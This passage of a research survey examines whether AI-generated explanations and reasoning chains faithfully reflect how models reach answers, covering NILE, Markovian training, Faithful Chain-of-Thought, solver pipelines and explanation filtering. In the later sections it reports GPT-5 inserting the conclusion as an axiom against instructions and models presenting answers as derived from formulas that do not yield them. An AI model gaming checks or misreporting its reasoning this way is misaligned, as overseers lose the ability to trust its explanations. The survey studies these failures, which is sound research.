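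In an invented example, the entailment explanation about the propeller scores −2 for its label and 2 against, the contradiction explanation scores 3 for and −3 against, and the neutral one scores 0 for. The combined scores are about −1.7 for entailment, 3.3 for contradiction and 0 for neutral, so contradiction has a probability of about 96 per cent. If the contradiction explanation were gibberish and scored 0 both for and against, contradiction would still win, with a probability of about 80 per cent, because the false entailment explanation counts in its favour. Kumar and Talukdar wanted this version to cope with missing or ambiguous explanations.

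Neither version can ignore the explanations completely. If the Independent interpreter did, it would give all three labels the same score and could only pick one at random. But it can easily use the explanations without using the reasons in them, by identifying from an explanation's form which label it was written for and then judging from the premise and hypothesis alone whether that label applies. "A propeller is a type of ball" would then only mark entailment, and any other sentence of that form would work as well.

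To block this shortcut, Kumar and Talukdar added *negative examples* to the training data. For a pair labelled entailment, they drew entailment explanations at random from other pairs and trained the interpreter to score the pair's own explanation above them. These explanations all have the same form, so the interpreter can't use form to tell them apart.

### The shuffling and erasure tests

Kumar and Talukdar then tested the interpreters on shuffled explanations, replacing those for each test pair with random ones of the same label type. This kept their form but made their content irrelevant to the pair, so an interpreter that uses the content should do badly.

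| Interpreter | Negative examples in training | Accuracy with original explanations | Accuracy with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| Independent | Yes | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| Aggregate | No | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Aggregate | Yes | 91.2% | 31.6% |

Without negative examples, the Independent interpreter lost only 3.5 points when its explanations were about other people and other objects, so it cannot have relied much on what they claimed. A user of that system would have read a sensible explanation beside a correct answer about 91.6 per cent of the time, but almost any explanation of that type would have led to the same answer. With negative examples, the same change reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing among three labels, while accuracy in ordinary use barely fell.

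An *erasure* test, which Kumar and Talukdar borrowed from research on highlights, had suggested the opposite. It removes part of the input and measures how accuracy changes. Removing the explanations reduced all four of these interpreters to 33.8 per cent accuracy, but the design guarantees this, because the three scores become identical. With the premise and hypothesis removed, the Independent interpreter scored 69.4 per cent when trained without negative examples and 46.1 per cent when trained with them. The higher figure is usually taken to mean that the explanations come closer to being sufficient for the answer, which would make the interpreter trained without negative examples more faithful.

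The reading is wrong because the test measures what an interpreter can extract from the explanations alone. Many explanations contain clues to the answer. For example, one can tell that a propeller is not a type of ball without seeing the premise. An interpreter may use such clues when the premise is removed but not when it is present. The interpreter trained with negative examples scored lower because it had learned to check whether an explanation fits its pair, which it cannot do without the pair.

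Erasing the explanations did reveal a bypass in a third version of the interpreter, called *Append*, which reads the question and all three explanations as one long text. Trained without negative examples, it scored 91.7 per cent with the explanations and 91.2 per cent without them, so nearly all of its accuracy came from bypassing the explanations.

The shuffling test also has a weakness, because shuffled explanations usually mention the wrong things, such as a stick when the pair is about children. An interpreter could learn to reject explanations whose words do not match the pair, and otherwise keep relying on form. It would score about 91 per cent on the original explanations and fail on shuffled ones, as NILE did. A harder test would change only a word or two so that the reason no longer holds, for instance by replacing "One cannot be smiling and frowning at the same time" with "One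 cannot be smiling and waving at the same time". Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix leaves room for other biases, but argue that the design has the advantage of letting researchers find and correct them one by one.

Reading NILE's explanations would not have revealed any of this. Kumar and Talukdar built a comparison system that chose a label from the two sentences alone and then displayed the explanation written by the generator for that label. On 100 test pairs, annotators judged an average of 81.4 of its explanations correct, compared with 82.4 for the Independent interpreter with negative examples.

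### The cost of hiding the question

If the interpreter never sees the premise and hypothesis, it cannot treat the explanation as a mere marker and base its answer on them. Kumar and Talukdar built this variant of NILE and called it NILE-PH. Hiding the premise and hypothesis lowered test accuracy by about six points, from 90.7 to 84.1 per cent with the Independent interpreter and from 90.9 to 85.3 per cent with the Aggregate one.

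The loss of accuracy was larger on unfamiliar text. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from more varied sources that none of the systems had trained on, the Independent interpreter scored 72.9 per cent with the question and 55.0 per cent without it. The comparison system that never read its explanations scored 79.3 per cent.

Poor explanations account for part of the lost accuracy, but even good ones can be insufficient. To measure this without the generator's mistakes, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave human explanations to interpreters based on T5, a transformer that turns one text into another. Adding the question to the explanation raised accuracy on e-SNLI only from 97.7 to 98.7 per cent, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked their workers for self-contained explanations. On CommonsenseQA, the gain was 5.6 points with three answer choices and 12.2 points with five.

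Wiegreffe and colleagues doubted that hiding the question from the answering model is the right design for tasks that need reasoning. They compared such a pipeline with a joint model that wrote a label and then an explanation. The pipeline used two separate T5 models, so it had twice as many parameters as the joint model.

| Task | Pipeline, question hidden | Joint generation | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
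| e-SNLI | 89.1% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, three choices | 53.5% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, five choices | 45.5% | 55.6% | 61.8% |

The joint model's explanations also pointed more clearly to the correct label. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave them to the pipeline's interpreter, which had been trained on human explanations. On the three-choice questions, it chose the correct answer 62.0 per cent of the time from the joint model's explanations and 53.5 per cent of the time from those of the pipeline's generator. They attribute the difference to the generator's training, which teaches it only to imitate explanations, not to choose the answer it has to explain.

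In this sense a joint model can tie its explanation to its answer more closely than a pipeline does. But it writes its label before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the label. At most, both come from the same internal process, and Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether they do.

One experiment added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Up to a certain level of noise, the model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a reasonable explanation. Slightly above that level, it produced no valid answer or explanation, only phrases such as "a hamburger is a hamburger". Answers and explanations failed at about the same level of noise on all three datasets. This is fairly weak evidence that the two are linked, since enough noise would probably ruin two unrelated outputs as well.

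Wiegreffe and colleagues' other, more specific test examines whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. They estimated which words mattered most for the label, removed them and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than removing random words did. Removing the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise hurt the label more than random removal did, so the two outputs draw on some of the same words. The researchers describe the properties measured by their two tests as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could pass both tests while using the shared words in quite different ways for the label and the explanation.

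### Explanations trained to be useful

The generators described so far learned by imitating explanations that people wrote. A developer can do without these by training a generator on whether its text leads to the right answer. Latcinnik and Berant (2020) did this for five-choice CommonsenseQA in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*. Their generator wrote a few words, which they called a hypothesis, and a classifier used the hypothesis to pick an answer.

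When the classifier was a large language model that also received the question, deleting the hypotheses did not change its accuracy, which stayed at 70.0 per cent. The classifier had as much information as the generator, so it could answer without the generator's text.

Latcinnik and Berant then tried a classifier that isn't given the question and is too simple to answer by itself. It represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers, measures how similar each word of the hypothesis is to each word of an answer choice, and picks the choice with the highest average similarity. This classifier scored at most 58.0 per cent, compared with 71.0 for an ordinary model that writes no explanation. Roughly seven of the 13 lost points seem to come from the classifier's simplicity, since a similar system that passed numbers instead of words scored 63.7.

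Training the simple and the large classifier together recovered almost all of the lost performance. The large classifier scored 70.9 per cent, and 60.7 per cent when the researchers removed the hypothesis at test time. It had evidently learned to use the hypothesis, though some of the drop may have occurred because it had never been trained without that input.

As the answers came to depend more on the explanations, the explanations turned into guesses at the answer, because the simple classifier rewards words that resemble the right answer. For "what would use a musical instrument?", where the right choice was "orchestra", the generator wrote "band orchestra music concert sing". Such a list shows the user which words the model associated with the question, but gives no reason for the answer. It can still reveal a lucky guess. For a question about what a good hostess does with a smile, the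 model wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", apparently confusing a hostess with a waitress, and still picked the right answer, "welcome guests", because the other choices were worse.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, apply the same idea to chains of thought. Just as the next state in a Markov process depends only on the current one, the answer here may depend only on the chain of thought. A single language model reads the question and writes a chain of limited length. The software then removes the question, along with the internal values from reading it, and the same model predicts the answer from the chain alone, so the structural guarantee holds.

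Training rewards chains that make the correct answer likely. If *y* is the correct answer and *e* the chain, the reward is

R = ln p(y | e) − ln p₀(y | e₀)

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and e₀ is the chain that this copy wrote. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 after the new chain and 0.20 after the old one, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Each round of training has four steps:

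1. The model writes several chains for the same question.
2. The software removes the question and computes the reward for each chain.
3. It compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the better chains more likely, and to make the correct answer more likely given a chain.

A penalty discourages the model from drifting from the frozen copy's writing style. Without it, the model might develop a code that scores well but that people can't read.

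Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on five tasks. For comparison, they trained a second version the same way but left the question visible.

| Task | Before training | Markovian training | Training with the question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
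| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Hiding the question lowered the score by 3.6 points on average, a smaller drop than NILE's. The drop was negligible on three of the tasks and large on MMLU, perhaps because a 150-token chain cannot hold everything that matters in a long exam question. The training method may partly explain the gap of about six points on GSM8K. A simpler variant, which only made good chains more likely and skipped the direct adjustment of the answer in step 4, scored 62.2 per cent on that task with the question hidden.

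The gains over the original model are probably smaller than they look. Each chain was limited to 100 tokens on GSM8K, and the untrained model often wasted them. When asked to add fifteen numbers, it gave general advice about addition and reached the limit before adding any. After training, it wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued to the total. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning to use the available tokens for the calculation.

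Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the chains by damaging between 20 and 100 per cent of the chain. They deleted tokens, changed letters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end. On ARC-Challenge, the Markovian model lost 25 points more accuracy than the model that could see the question. The difference was 11 points on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU.

The Markovian model is unsurprisingly more fragile, because it can read only its chain. The test is more informative about the other model, which can also read the question. On ARC-Challenge, that model could evidently recover many answers from the question when its chain was damaged. On sums it could not, and it was even slightly more fragile than the Markovian model, although it could still read all fifteen numbers. Its chain therefore mattered on sums even though the model was not restricted to reading it. This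 fits the finding in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) that ordinary chains influence the answer more as tasks get harder for the model.

None of this shows which part of the chain the answer depends on. The chain for the example sum ends with "The answer is 761", so the model need only copy the last number. Wang and colleagues warned about explanations that just state the answer, and these chains do state it, though only after the working. Viteri and colleagues concede that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a chain to match. They think this unlikely for hard problems, because the model has too few steps before it starts writing. The theorem by He and colleagues supports that argument for maximally serial tasks but not for sums, since shallow circuits can add a list of numbers.

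Viteri and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by giving Llama's chains to other models. As training went on, the chains helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2 more on GSM8K. This makes a hidden code unlikely, since GPT-2 is probably too weak to decode anything sophisticated. The result does not show that the reasoning steps matter, because GPT-2 can also benefit from a chain that ends by stating the answer. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the chain is sufficient for the answer, and leave open whether it mirrors the model's internal computation.

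### An answer and an explanation from the same reasoning

A reasoning chain that helps a model compute an answer may not explain that answer well to a user. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, separate these two purposes. Their model first writes a compact reasoning sequence that people need not be able to read. Two separate runs then continue from that sequence, one with the command "ANSWER" and the other with the command "EXPLAIN". Neither run has access to the other's output, so the model cannot make up an explanation to suit an answer it has already read.

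Cahlik and colleagues trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers with known steps. One classifier was an invented procedure for deciding whether to issue a mortgage. For an applicant with a loan of 92 per cent of the property's value and an income of $83,000, the reasoning sequence was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits record the results of four comparisons, and the last records the decision to issue the mortgage. The EXPLAIN run generated an explanation from these digits and the application. It included the statements that the loan-to-value ratio was above 79 per cent and that the income was below $110,000.

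Answers and explanations agreed much more often with a reasoning sequence. In one task, the models imitated a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons, up to seven steps deep. Without a reasoning sequence, the answer and the explanation reached the same decision only 44 to 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With one, they agreed at least 99.5 per cent of the time for every model. In the mortgage task, agreement rose from 82–88 per cent to 100 per cent.

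For the decision tree, the models got between 72 and 88 per cent of decisions right with the reasoning sequence, and the answers and explanations were wrong together. Their agreement therefore can't be explained by both runs solving the problem correctly. Cahlik and colleagues also flipped digits in the sequences of one model, Llama 3 8B, and almost all the changes carried over to the explanations and the answers. Both runs could see the original question and could have bypassed the sequence, but this model seems to have rarely done so.

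The explanations became less accurate when the model wrote a compact reasoning sequence first. Without the sequence, they reached the right decision in at least 97.5 per cent of cases on the decision tree, because a detailed explanation is itself a chain of thought with room to work through each comparison. The compact sequence left out some of that detail and introduced mistakes, which carried over into the explanations. This is an improvement for a user who wants to know why the model answered as it did, since an accurate explanation of a decision the model did not make would be misleading.

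The sequence ends with the decision, so the ANSWER run may copy the last digit whether or not the earlier digits support it. The comparisons listed in the explanation would then have no direct part in the answer, though they may have influenced the last digit when the model wrote it. Cahlik and colleagues could write correct sequences for training because they knew every step of the classifiers, but nobody has such a list of steps for most questions people ask a language model.

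## Experiments with programs and logic solvers as interpreters

A trained interpreter may ignore the explanation, or use it in a way that no person would. Some developers therefore have the generator write its explanation as a program or a set of logical statements, and use ordinary software to compute the answer from it. The software gives the same result every time, so anyone can rerun it to check the answer.

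### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate the question into code with comments in plain English. A *deterministic solver*, software that always returns the same output for the same input, then runs the code. For school mathematics, the code is in Python.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. A translation in this format might be:

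```
# 1. How many clips in April? (independent, support: "48 of her friends")
april = 48
# 2. How many clips in May? (depends on 1, support: "half as many")
may = april / 2
# 3. How many altogether? (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = april + may
```

Python sets `april` to 48, calculates 24 for `may`, and returns 72.

The solver receives only the code, so the structural guarantee holds. Training also cannot change what a plus sign means in Python, though it can give words a private meaning. A user can test a counterfactual by hand, for example by changing 48 to 50 in the code, which gives 75.

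The guarantee covers only the step from the code to the answer, not why the model wrote that code. A program with the single line `answer = 72` would satisfy it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage, where the model writes the code, remains opaque.

The guarantee also does not cover the comments, which Python ignores, although they are the only part that many users can read. Lyu and colleagues tested, for instance, whether the code used the earlier results listed in its comments. Depending on the dataset, between 1.0 and 8.9 per cent of outputs failed at least one such test.

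The evaluation covered ten datasets and used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The solver was a planning program for the kitchen robot's tasks and a small set of kinship rules for questions about families. For the last column below, the model wrote the same kind of program but then had to state the answer itself.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Program without solver |
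|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Working out dates | 51.3% | 59.9% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 58.9% | 40.9% |
| SayCan (plans for a kitchen robot) | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 63.9% | 72.5% | 63.0% | – |

On GSM8K, Codex could evidently write many programs that it could not execute itself. An ordinary chain of thought has an advantage over a program without a solver because it includes the intermediate results, whereas the program contains only instructions for calculating them. In SayCan, each step of the program corresponds to one action in the plan, so little computation is left for the solver.

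StrategyQA was the one dataset where the method clearly failed. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model has to recall the densities of pears and water and write them in Datalog, a logic programming language. The solver then only compares the two numbers. Lyu and colleagues found that mistakes in Datalog's syntax made up 29 per cent of their method's errors on questions that ordinary chain of thought got right.

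The facts in such programs can also be false. Paid workers checked samples of chains that had led to correct answers, and judged 92 per cent of the mathematics chains fully correct but only 66.7 per cent of the StrategyQA chains. One chain led to the correct conclusion that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. That explanation is faithful because the program produced the answer, but it is partly false.

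### Separate steps without a solver

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) also separates the steps of reasoning, but uses a language model for all of them. A selection model reads a question and a list of facts, and picks a few of the facts. It can only score facts on the list, so it cannot invent one. An inference model then reads the selected facts, but not the question, and writes a new fact, which is added to the list. After a fixed number of rounds, the last new fact is the answer. When asked what colour Greg is, the system selected the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. Greg is also a lion, so it answered "white".

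On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75 per cent with this method and 41.32 per cent with chain of thought. A model forty times larger scored 44.03 per cent with chain of thought. Without any written reasoning, the smaller model scored 2.94 per cent, mostly because the marking required an exact match. When it chose from listed answers instead, it scored 57.31 per cent.

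The inference model is not given the question, but a new fact still may not follow from the selected ones, because the model can draw on its own knowledge of lions. The selection model is given the question, so it could choose facts to suit an answer it had already reached, like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example.

### Weighing explanations for and against

Programs suit questions that can be solved by a definite method. For everyday claims, a model can often produce a reasonable argument for either side, and some of its arguments will be wrong. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) collect such arguments and use a solver to find the most consistent set. The name comes from Socrates' method of questioning people until their beliefs contradict one another.

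The method decides whether a statement is true or false:

1. The language model completes "True, because …" and "False, because …" for the statement, several times each.
2. Software asks the model whether each explanation is true, and whether its negation is true. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, that branch of the tree stops there.
3. Otherwise the explanation becomes a new statement, and the model writes explanations for and against it.
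4. At a maximum depth of two, the software removes any branch that does not end in a statement the model judges consistently.
5. The software gives weights to the remaining statements and relations, and passes them to a solver.

Suppose the model assigns probability p(E) to explanation *E* being true and p(not E) to its negation being true. The weight of the belief in *E* is

(p(E) − p(not E)) / (p(E) + p(not E))

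The relation between *E* and the answer it supports also has a weight, which depends on how much likelier the model is to write *E* for that answer than for the opposite one:

p(E | answer) / (p(E | answer) + p(E | opposite answer))

A *weighted MAX-SAT* solver then labels every statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied beliefs and relations.

Jung and colleagues use the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", which I'll call *Q* here.

 

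- *A*, an explanation against *Q*, is "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek".
- *B*, an invented explanation for *Q*, is "Every starship captain is a Star Wars character".

Suppose that the model gives *A* a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, so the belief in *A* has a weight of 0.8. For *B* the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.2. Let the relation "if *A*, then not *Q*" have a weight of 0.9 and "if *B*, then *Q*" a weight of 0.7. The weights add up to 2.6, but no labelling satisfies everything. These four of the eight possible labellings score highest:

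| *Q* | *A* | *B* | What the labelling violates | Total weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | belief in *B* (0.2) | 2.4 |
| False | True | True | "if *B*, then *Q*" (0.7) | 1.9 |
| True | False | True | belief in *A* (0.8) | 1.8 |
| True | True | True | "if *A*, then not *Q*" (0.9) | 1.7 |

The solver therefore answers that Captain Kirk is not part of Star Wars, keeps *A* as an explanation and rejects *B*. It acts as both filter and interpreter. The model's direct judgment of *Q* has no weight of its own, so it cannot override the explanations.

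Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. They compared it with direct answers and with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over many chains of thought.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Self-consistency | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 (common sense) | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
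| CREAK (facts and common sense) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

A tree with only one level scored 61.3 per cent on Com2Sense, so most of the gain there came from questioning the explanations themselves. The version in the table also used a second network, RoBERTa, trained on natural language inference, to identify which statements entail or contradict each other, and gave each such relation a weight of 1. With the original relation weights instead, accuracy on Com2Sense was 65.6 per cent.

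Anyone who has the statements and weights can recompute the answer, but the weights come from neural networks and nothing in the output explains them. A user who sees only the surviving statements also cannot tell whether the opposite answer came close to winning.

### Repairing a graph of beliefs

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar solver to a much larger set of statements. Its system, REFLEX, turns each answer to a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks a language model for premises that would together prove it. It then asks for premises that would prove those premises, and so on. The resulting *belief graph* has more than 350 statements per question on average. In this work, a model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true.

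Unlike maieutic prompting, REFLEX also asks the model whether each set of premises really implies its conclusion. Further rules state that a statement and its negation should not both be true, and that one answer should be chosen. The solver changes labels from true to false, or the reverse, to minimise

total cost = cost of changed beliefs + cost of broken rules

The penalty for changing a belief is larger if the model was more confident in it. In one example, the question is what heating ice will do, and the correct choice is that it will leave a puddle. The model initially rejected this choice. But it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply the one it had rejected. The change with the smallest penalty was to accept the correct choice.

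Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of mostly scientific questions, using an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. To measure consistency, they took the rules whose premises the system believed and calculated the share whose conclusions it also believed.

| Dataset | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
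| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The solver's objective penalises broken rules, so the gain in consistency is unsurprising. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the beliefs were more consistent. In a manual check of 50 wrong answers, about 30 per cent were attributed to missing rules and about 30 per cent to false beliefs that the solver did not correct. The model also generated bad rules. From "Some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and the premise that breathing is a kind of movement, it derived that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

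Kassner and colleagues call the explanations faithful to the overall system of model and solver, and make no claim about the model's internal reasoning. The distinction matters most when the solver changes a belief, because the explanation then accurately describes how the system chose its answer but includes a statement that the language model would deny if asked directly.

### Errors in translation

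*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a pipeline in which a language model translates a problem into symbols, a solver works out the answer, and a third component puts the answer back into words. The pipeline guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. This is a different sense of "faithful" from the one used so far. If a wrong translation determined the answer, the explanation is still faithful in the earlier sense, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked. Below, *accurate* describes a translation that preserves the question's meaning.

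The smiling children need three lines of logic:

- Premise: Smiling(children)
- Background rule: for every x, if Smiling(x), then not Frowning(x)
- Hypothesis: Frowning(children)

The premise and the rule together contradict the hypothesis, so a solver returns "contradiction". But if the model writes "Frowns" in the hypothesis and "Frowning" in the rule, the solver treats them as unrelated properties and returns "neutral". *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists mismatched names among the common mistakes, along with missing brackets, invented premises and the loss of "for every". *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that will not run, and so produce an error message, from those that run without an error but have the wrong meaning.

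Newer models make few errors of the first kind. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. When they did both in one pass, between 87 and 99 per cent of outputs passed Lean's checks. When the models could choose which answer to give, their accuracy was 85 to 87 per cent on one set of problems and 70 to 72 per cent on the other.

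Lean checks whether a proof follows from its axioms, but not whether the axioms match the English. A model could therefore add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating of this kind in the one-pass experiments, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead.

Accuracy fell to between 59 and 76 per cent when one stage produced a fixed translation and a second stage wrote the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, although the prompt prohibited changing them. In 59 of the 105 classified cases, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages' outputs reveals the added axioms immediately.

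DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they occurred in the first stage. In one case, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was about the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned those Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid, the answer was correct, and another language model that checked the translation did not detect the error.

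These counts probably understate the errors because they depend on that checker, Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the translation accurate in 95 of 124 one-pass cases where a model had proved a wrong answer. A valid proof from accurate, consistent premises cannot reach a false conclusion, so in those 95 cases either the checker missed an error or the benchmark was faulty. Kim and colleagues found contradictory premises or wrong labels in eight problems.

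Their setup also lacks part of the guarantee in Faithful Chain-of-Thought, because the language model writes the final answer after the proof. In the Olympic example, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom and completed the proof, but then answered "Uncertain". Answering this way was more honest than reporting the proof's result, but it shows that the proof did not determine the answer.

One remedy is to translate a question several times. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LINC, a system that runs a solver on each translation and returns the most common answer. Voting reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but not of a mistake the model makes every time. It also complicates the explanation, because a winning program shown to the user does produce the displayed answer but was only one of several votes.

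### Solvers compared with direct answers

Codex needed a solver partly because it was bad at arithmetic. Stronger models calculate more reliably, so a solver prevents fewer mistakes, but errors in translating the problem for it do as much harm as before. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without a solver on natural language inference, using clauses from confidentiality agreements as the premises. Each model first answered directly, then translated the text into logic. The solver Z3 computed one answer from the formulas, and the model gave another by reasoning over the same formulas.

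| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48 per cent. The solver beat direct answers only with Claude's translations, which suggests that the design improves on direct answers once translations are good enough. With the other models, the solver often returned "neutral" for statements that the clause did entail, because the formulas lacked something the proof needed. Direct answers tended to make the opposite mistake, labelling neutral statements as entailments. Claude did this in 20.3 per cent of all examples when it answered directly, and in 3.9 per cent when Z3 used its formulas.

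Every model was more accurate when it reasoned over the formulas itself than when Z3 did, but then there was no guarantee that its answer followed from them. All five sometimes reported a result as if they had worked through the logic when Z3 gave a different result for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. A user would see an answer beside a formal derivation that does not lead to it. This is the bypass again, but the derivation makes the answer look more authoritative.

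### Questions that resist translation

Contracts are hard to translate because they leave much unsaid. One clause in the study by Wang and colleagues limits the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled their examples by strict logic, 71 changed from entailment to neutral and 14 changed the other way. Two trained annotators agreed on 81 per cent of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause said enough to support the conclusion.

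A translator can add missing assumptions, such as the background rule about smiling and frowning. The solver does not check whether these assumptions are reasonable, so that judgment is left to the language model and may determine the answer. Users who can read the formula can at least see an added assumption and reject it.

Ambiguous wording causes similar trouble. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that ordinary language is flexible, which makes it useful to people but unsuitable for software that needs a single exact meaning. REFLEX, for example, was asked which kind of reservoir could "always" provide fresh water. It rejected the expected answer, mountain glaciers, because glaciers will not always exist. When asked what could fill a beach ball, it found valid arguments for both oxygen and water. The question called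 for the best answer, but REFLEX's logical rules could not express that.

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the strict logic when a translation fails or a question has no unique answer. This lets a system handle more questions, but the more its answer depends on the language model's judgement, the less a user can verify by rerunning the solver.

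## Experiments on filtering explanations

Most filters are neural networks, but maieutic prompting uses a solver as its filter. In the usual method, *overgenerating and filtering*, a language model generates several explanations for the same question and the filter selects which to pass on. What the filter selects for determines whether the displayed explanation is more faithful as a result.

### Human approval

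In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) built a filter for explanations written by GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters. They showed GPT-3 up to 24 examples of explained answers, then gave it a new question with the correct answer and had it write an explanation. For a CommonsenseQA question about the result of applying for a job, where the correct choice is "being employed", GPT-3 wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome".

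GPT-3 wrote five explanations per question, the first by always choosing the most likely next word and the other four with some randomness. Three paid workers judged whether each explanation was acceptable. The table shows how often all three accepted an explanation, for 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and 250 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends.

| Explanation | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
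|---|---|---|
| The first explanation | 46.3% | 31.5% |
| A random one of the other four | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| At least one of the five | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| The one chosen by the filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |

The filter was T0, a smaller language model trained on 4,500 rated explanations per task to predict the workers' judgments. It scored each candidate explanation alongside the question and the correct answer, and selected the one most likely to be acceptable. On both tasks it achieved more than a third of the improvement that a perfect filter would have made over the first explanation.

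Some of what the filter learned did not depend on the question. A version given only the explanations chose an acceptable one 47.3 per cent of the time on CommonsenseQA, compared with 30.6 per cent for random choice. The workers' approval also correlated more strongly with correct grammar (0.31) than with whether the explanation supported the answer (0.22).

Workers compared GPT-3's explanations with human ones from ECQA, a collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA. They preferred GPT-3's first explanations 45.7 per cent of the time and its filtered explanations 70.1 per cent of the time.

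None of these figures measures faithfulness, because GPT-3 explained the correct answer even when it would have chosen a different one. When it had to choose, it was right on only 50.8 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46 per cent of the SNLI pairs, so about half of its explanations supported answers it would not have chosen. Workers rated those explanations about as highly as the others. They never saw GPT-3's own answers, so a filter trained on their judgments could not learn to recognise such explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against using these explanations in deployed systems until researchers understand this behaviour better.

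### How selecting for plausibility can reduce faithfulness

A filter can lower the share of explanations that are faithful, even if every explanation it passes sounds better than the ones it rejects. In an invented example, a generator writes 100 explanations, and 40 of them name the real cause of the model's answer. A filter for plausibility passes 30 per cent of those 40 and 80 per cent of the other 60, which leaves 12 explanations that name the real cause and 48 that do not. The faithful share falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

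In general, let *f* be the faithful share before filtering, *a* the proportion of faithful explanations that pass, and *b* the proportion of the rest that pass. Then

faithful share after filtering = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

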